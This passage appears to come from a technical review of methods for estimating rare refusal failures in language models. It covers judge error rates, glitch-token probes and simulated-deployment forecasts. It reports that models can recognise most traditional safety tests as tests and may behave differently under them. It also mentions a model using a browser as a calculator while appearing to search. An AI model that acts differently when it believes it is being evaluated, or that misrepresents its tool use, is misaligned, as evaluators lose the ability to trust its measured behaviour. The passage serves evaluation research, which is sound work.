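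*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) also splits rare events into levels, but for models accessible only through prompts, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It estimates the probability of extremely long or repetitive replies with as few as 200 evaluations. Length works well because it rises gradually towards the extreme. A label of "refused" or "answered" has no intermediate levels, so a refusal test would need a graded score, such as how much harmful detail a reply contains.

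Their probabilities apply only to the artificial prompts they generate, which are strings of tokens chosen by position in another model's embedding space. These positions are centred on the average embedding. Many of GPT-2's glitch tokens lie close to its average embedding, so such prompts may contain more under-trained tokens than normal text does. That would make the estimates less relevant to ordinary use but possibly more useful for finding failures caused by such tokens.

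Kim and colleagues' approach suits a test divided into groups particularly well. They start with random combinations of values, see which ones fail, and sample those values more often in the next round, again correcting for the oversampling at the end. In the best case, random sampling needed 156 times as many runs. A tester could replace the names and numbers with languages, formats and tokens. But the method needs some failures to start from, and they left out the combinations of model and problem where failures were too rare to find.

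### Judge errors on unusual text

All of these estimates depend on a judge that may misread unusual text. Suppose the judge recognises a share s of real refusals and wrongly labels a share f of other replies as refusals. A true refusal rate r then appears as

s·r + f·(1 − r),

and the difference between the rates for harmful and harmless requests appears as (s − f) times its true size, if the judge makes errors equally often on both kinds.

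In Aziz and colleagues' human check of 600 replies in low-resource languages, the judge agreed with the annotators on 92.5%. But most of the replies weren't refusals, so a judge that never reported a refusal would have agreed on about 79%. The published agreement statistics imply that the judge detected about 90% of refusals and wrongly labelled about 7% of other replies as refusals. With those error rates, a true difference of 60 points would appear as about 50. If the same judge detected 99% of refusals in English and mislabelled only 1% of other replies, the same difference would appear as about 59. The model would therefore seem nine points worse in the low-resource languages even if it behaved the same way in both.

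Besides misreading glitch tokens, a judge model may fail to decode an encoded reply and label a harmful answer as nonsense. Giving the judge the plain version of each request would help, as would decoding or translating the replies first. A tester can measure s and f separately for each group by having people label a sample of that group's replies, including some that the judge labelled safe.

When harmful replies are rare, false alarms can outnumber them. If 10 of 10,000 replies are harmful and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the others, it produces about 100 false alarms. People would need to check every flagged reply before trusting a measured rate of harmful replies that low.

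### What current tools and developers measure

garak, an open-source program that scans language models for weaknesses, includes a probe for glitch tokens. The probe's stated goal is to "make the model fail to repeat a word", and all six of its prompts ask the model to repeat a string. A model could fail every prompt and still refuse harmful requests that contain the same strings. It could also repeat them all correctly and refuse less often when they appear.

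The probe is off by default and comes in a full version and a faster one with 100 strings. Many of the strings are GPT-2 tokens from Rumbelow and Watkins's investigation. A newer tokenizer may split them into ordinary pieces, so passing the probe is weak evidence about the newer model's own glitch tokens. To test refusals, a developer would have to replace the strings with tokens from the model's own vocabulary and the prompts with matched harmful and harmless requests.

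OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much broader test. A new model wrote the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, and a judge model counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed content. The resulting forecasts of how often each kind would occur were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the test set-up and the real product.

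They also compared their forecasts with the "Challenging Prompts" results in OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. Those prompts come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. When the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts. A score on prompts chosen for their difficulty is therefore a poor guide to changes in ordinary use.

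Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real use, it identified at least 98.9% of the runs from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. A long series of harmful requests in look-alike letters would be easy to recognise as a test. Placing the altered requests in otherwise ordinary conversations might make the test harder to recognise.

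Simulated traffic can still miss rare inputs. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The main tests also left out traffic from the API, through which other companies' software sends requests. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. For example, a language that makes up 0.1% of traffic would account for about 1,000 conversations in a random sample of one million. A developer could test 20,000 conversations in that language, publish their failure rate separately, and still give the language a weight of 0.1% in the overall average.
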